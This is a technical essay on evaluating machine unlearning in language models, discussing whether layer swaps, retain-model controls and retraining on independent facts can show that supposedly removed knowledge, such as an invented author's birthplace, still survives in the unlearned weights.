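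PAVA's success with the top-ranked layers is compatible with this because it concerns a different kind of prediction. The paper repeated the tracing for four other groups of 25 people, and the top seven layers were identical for three groups and differed by one layer for the fourth. Fang and colleagues likewise found similar MLP patterns for general facts, Harry Potter and BBC news. Averaged tracing scores therefore seem to reflect the model more than any particular fact. They can help to find layers that generally tolerate training, even if the scores for Odile Marrant's birthplace give no specific guidance on where to edit that fact.

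The finding applies only partly to weight swaps. Causal tracing, like any activation patching, can credit a layer with the effects of earlier layers. A weight swap avoids this problem. If restoring layer 12 brings "Tartu" back, the changes in that layer were helping to block the answer in that model, even if another layer would be better to edit. But like causal tracing, a swap can't predict where a new training run would succeed, because training can produce the same behaviour by changing different weights. Finding out whether layer 12 is a good place for the next unlearning run would still require training that layer alone.

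## Does recovery after a swap show that the knowledge was still in the model?

Recovery after a swap does not by itself show that the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. Suppose restoring the original layer 12 brings "Tartu" back with a recovery fraction of 0.8. The other layers may still have held the birthplace, with the unlearned layer 12 only blocking it, but the same result could occur if the original layer 12 contains the birthplace and the swap put it back.

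Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that makes the problem easy to see. Suppose Marrant had been born in Riga and the training data had said so. The original model's weights would then be different. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the unlearned weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. Deeb and Roger write this as

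I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where U(θ) stands for the unlearned weights, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. The definition only covers facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data.

A hybrid model can fail this test even if the unlearned model passes it. The hybrid contains layer 12 from the original model, and that layer's weights may well depend on whether Marrant was born in Tartu or Riga. The hybrid could then name the right city even if the unlearned model retained no trace of it.

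Transplants into base models have shown that copied weights can supply facts the receiving model never learned, so recovery after a swap may not mean the knowledge was still there. The same doubt applies to the recovery Hong and colleagues got by patching MLP coefficients, because the original model computed those coefficients with its knowledge intact. It doesn't apply to the value vectors they restored, because restoring them recovered almost none of the knowledge.

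### Putting the original layer into a retain model

A retain model, which never trained on Marrant's page, can help separate the two explanations. The researcher puts the same original layer into it and asks the same question. If the retain model also outputs "Tartu", the layer can supply the answer. If only the unlearned model does, its other layers must still have held at least part of the answer.

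The result needs its own scale, because the retain model starts from a different score:

T(S) = [s(retain model with S) − s(retain model)] / [s(original) − s(retain model)]

T(S) is 0 if the original layers in S leave the retain model's score unchanged, and 1 if they raise it to the original model's score. The table gives invented probabilities of "Tartu" for two cases. The original model's probability is 0.90 in both.

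| Model that receives the original layer 12 | Before the swap | After, if the layer supplies the answer | After, if the swap removes a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Retain model | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The recovery fraction is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the restoration alone. But T is 0.65/0.85 ≈ 0.76 in the first case and 0.01/0.85 ≈ 0.01 in the second.

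In the first case, the recovery is not evidence that the unlearned model still contained the birthplace. Another layer might have held a second copy, but the swap gives no reason to think so.

In the second case, the unlearned model's other layers contribute something that the retain model's layers lack, but they may not hold the whole answer. For example, layer 12 might turn "Marrant" into an internal code that layer 20 turns into "Tartu". If unlearning damaged only layer 12, restoring it would bring the answer back. Putting the same layer into a retain model would not produce the answer, because that model's layer 20 never learned the code.

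Putting the retain model's layer 12 into the unlearned model would help here. That layer has never learned anything about Marrant, so if "Tartu" returns, the rest of the unlearned model must have held it. If it doesn't, either the original layer 12 contributed some of the knowledge or the retain model's layer doesn't work with the unlearned model's other layers.

Poor fit could also make the main control unreliable. The original and retain models share a pretrained ancestor but were fine-tuned separately, so an original layer may fit the unlearned model better than the retain model. The usual unrelated questions would reveal general damage, but not a mismatch that affects only answers about Marrant.

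The retain model's starting score also needs checking question by question. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a TOFU retain model correctly answered a considerable share of questions about authors it had never seen, including some that seem hard to guess. Questions the retain model already answers correctly can't show whether a layer supplied the answer, so it is best to leave them out.

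As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this control on an unlearned language model. The Unlearning Depth Score uses a retain model as its baseline, but it patches activations instead of swapping weights. The models needed for a weight swap are available, because *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) released more than 450 models, including models trained with and without the TOFU forget set.

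Deeb and Roger built one model that is an example of the second case, with the answer known in advance. They froze the second half of a language model's layers and trained the first half on invented birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays, compared with 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

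Deeb and Roger didn't swap any layers, but the result of one swap follows from their design. Restoring the second half would bring back the model with 98% accuracy, even though the restored layers had never trained on any birthdays. The recovery fraction would be 1, entirely from removing an obstruction.

### Retraining without the original weights

Retraining an unlearned model avoids putting back original weights, but the training data can also teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger therefore split the forget set into independent facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Learning one person's random birthday doesn't help the model infer another's, so if the model recovers the second birthday, the unlearned weights must have held it. Guo and colleagues later used this kind of test on KUnBR.

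The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 8B, covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were guesses and 88% somewhat overstates the recovery.

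The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but models unlearned with the other two methods stayed below 35% of the original's accuracy. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods left little for retraining to recover. Settings probably matter, since gradient difference left much more to recover in Guo and colleagues' tests on the same kind of birthdays.

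The retain-model control is practical mainly for facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, and those may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Even if a control run on TOFU showed that the restored layers supply the answers, that result might not hold for knowledge learned in pretraining, such as facts about Harry Potter.

Failure to recover the answers doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts may not uncover the others.

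Research on image classifiers shows that recovery can be misleading without a control. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class, such as one kind of animal, by retraining only the final layer on synthetic vectors instead of real images. They did the same to models retrained from scratch without the class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, these control models rose from 0% to an average of 46.7% accuracy on a class they had never seen, because their earlier layers had learned features general enough to recognize it.

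Scores rose from about 0% to 33.5% for models unlearned with Finetune and to 35.7% for those unlearned with SalUn. Control models that never had the knowledge scored higher, so these increases don't show that hidden knowledge came back. Scores for models unlearned with Bad Teacher rose to 97.1%, which is much better evidence that something about the class survived.

The result of the comparison can also reverse depending on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) describes retraining image generators to produce a forgotten class again. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than the control that had never seen the class, but on faces, every unlearned model regained more.

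Dorna and colleagues compared how much unlearned and retain models gained from training on the TOFU forget set. They divided the retain model's gain by the unlearned model's and capped the ratio at 1. When they measured gains by word overlap with the true answers, the ratio was 0.48, which means that many unlearned models gained more than the retain model. They interpret these larger gains as faster relearning. But an unlearned model often starts lower, so it has more room to gain. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.80 while the retain model rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.57 even though both end at the same level.

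### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, briefly retrained unlearned models and sorted them by whether their performance recovered. They mainly used Yi-6B, from which they tried to remove computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen-2.5-7B, from which they tried to remove mathematics problems. They tested six main unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, with up to 100 deletion requests in a row. The retraining data was never larger than the forget set.

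They also compared the models' internal states, layer by layer:

- **PCA similarity and shift.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's states vary most. Similarity compares the main direction before and after unlearning, and shift measures how far the average state has moved. Averaging this movement over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- **CKA.** This measure checks whether inputs that had similar states in the original model still have similar states.
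- **Fisher information.** This is the average squared gradient for each weight, and shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to it.

The table shows Yi-6B after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent, and then after retraining on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance from the original |
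|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model nearly collapsed and then recovered fully, but at the highest rate it stayed broken. PCA distance separated these cases before any retraining, much more clearly than accuracy did.

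The retraining data here was the forget set, so the model could have learned it again. Xu and colleagues therefore compared retraining on different kinds of data in a separate run, where accuracy was 0.0% after unlearning. A tenth of the forget set brought accuracy back to 67.3%. The same amount of retain-set or unrelated text had almost no effect, but an amount equal to the full forget set brought accuracy back to 75.9% with retain-set text and 65.7% with unrelated text.

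The rise to 65.7% doesn't necessarily show that the forgotten texts themselves had survived, even though unrelated data can't teach them, because much of it may be general language ability coming back. The accuracy figure seems to be the share of words or tokens that the model predicts correctly in running text, and any competent language model can predict many of those. Unlearning had also wrecked the model's performance on everything else. A retain model's score on the same texts would show how much of the rise is general ability, but the comparisons are with the original model. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), comparison with the original measures how much a model has changed, and comparison with retrained models tests whether the change resembles real removal.

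The evidence that general ability survived is much stronger. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 39.6% to 0.0%, then returned to 39.9% after retraining on the abstracts and code. Such brief retraining could hardly have taught the model to solve these problems from scratch.

The permanent collapse is equally hard to interpret as removal of the knowledge. A retain model should be able to learn from the forget set, but the model unlearned at the highest rate scored only 2.1% after training on it. That model had apparently lost much of its ability to learn as well as its knowledge.

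Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that was permanent but limited to the forget set. The best candidate came from a version of gradient difference that updates only selected weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8%, and retraining on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is warranted because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forget set. Retain-set accuracy had also fallen by almost 10 points.

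### Small changes near the output

Xu and colleagues explain reversible forgetting with the same kind of first-order estimate that predicts the effect of restoring a layer. If the gradient is large for some weights near the output, a tiny change to those weights can make an answer much less probable without altering the earlier layers. They suggest that forgetting becomes irreversible when changes to the weights are too large and widespread for the estimate to hold.

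An extreme example shows that the first part is possible. Suppose the logit of "Tartu" is 2 higher than that of the next city, and unlearning changes only the row for "Tartu" in the unembedding matrix, lowering its logit by 3. The model now gives the wrong city, but its internal states are all identical to the original's, so PCA similarity and CKA would both be 1. Restoring that row would bring back the correct answer.

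The estimate doesn't show that unlearning works this way. It applies to any weights with a large gradient, wherever they are. Xu and colleagues trained whole models and inferred from similar internal states that the important change was near the output, but they didn't restore the last layers to check. Similarity is also weak evidence that a particular fact survives, as Lee and colleagues showed when CKA performed poorly in their tests.

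### Suppressed knowledge or a new model?

Many researchers think these results show suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods block sensitive outputs while the hidden states keep the knowledge. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt alone can recover some answers. The weights are unchanged in that case, so the unlearned model must have been able to produce those answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also fits this view. It reports that retraining on texts with the same sentence structure as the forget set revived its content more than retraining on texts on the same topic did, as you'd expect if unlearning had partly blocked a way of answering.

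*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", adds that lowering the probability of an answer doesn't by itself bring a model closer to a retain model.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view that an experiment which changes the weights examines a different model. They raise this objection to both weight editing and further fine-tuning. It is especially strong for restoration, because the researcher copies part of the original model into the unlearned one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extracted more of the deleted text by using an original model and a retrained one together than by using the original alone, although the retrained model had been trained without that text. They didn't swap layers, but the same caution applies to swaps, because extracting deleted text from a pair of models that includes the original doesn't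 show that the other model retained it.

Retraining on independent facts can show that knowledge was still in the unlearned model, despite the objection that retraining produces a new model. If birthdays are random, one person's birthday carries no information about another's, so whatever a model retrained on the first birthday knows about the second came from the unlearned weights. The same reasoning applies to swapping in a layer from a retain model, but not to swapping in a layer from the original model, which may itself contain the answer.
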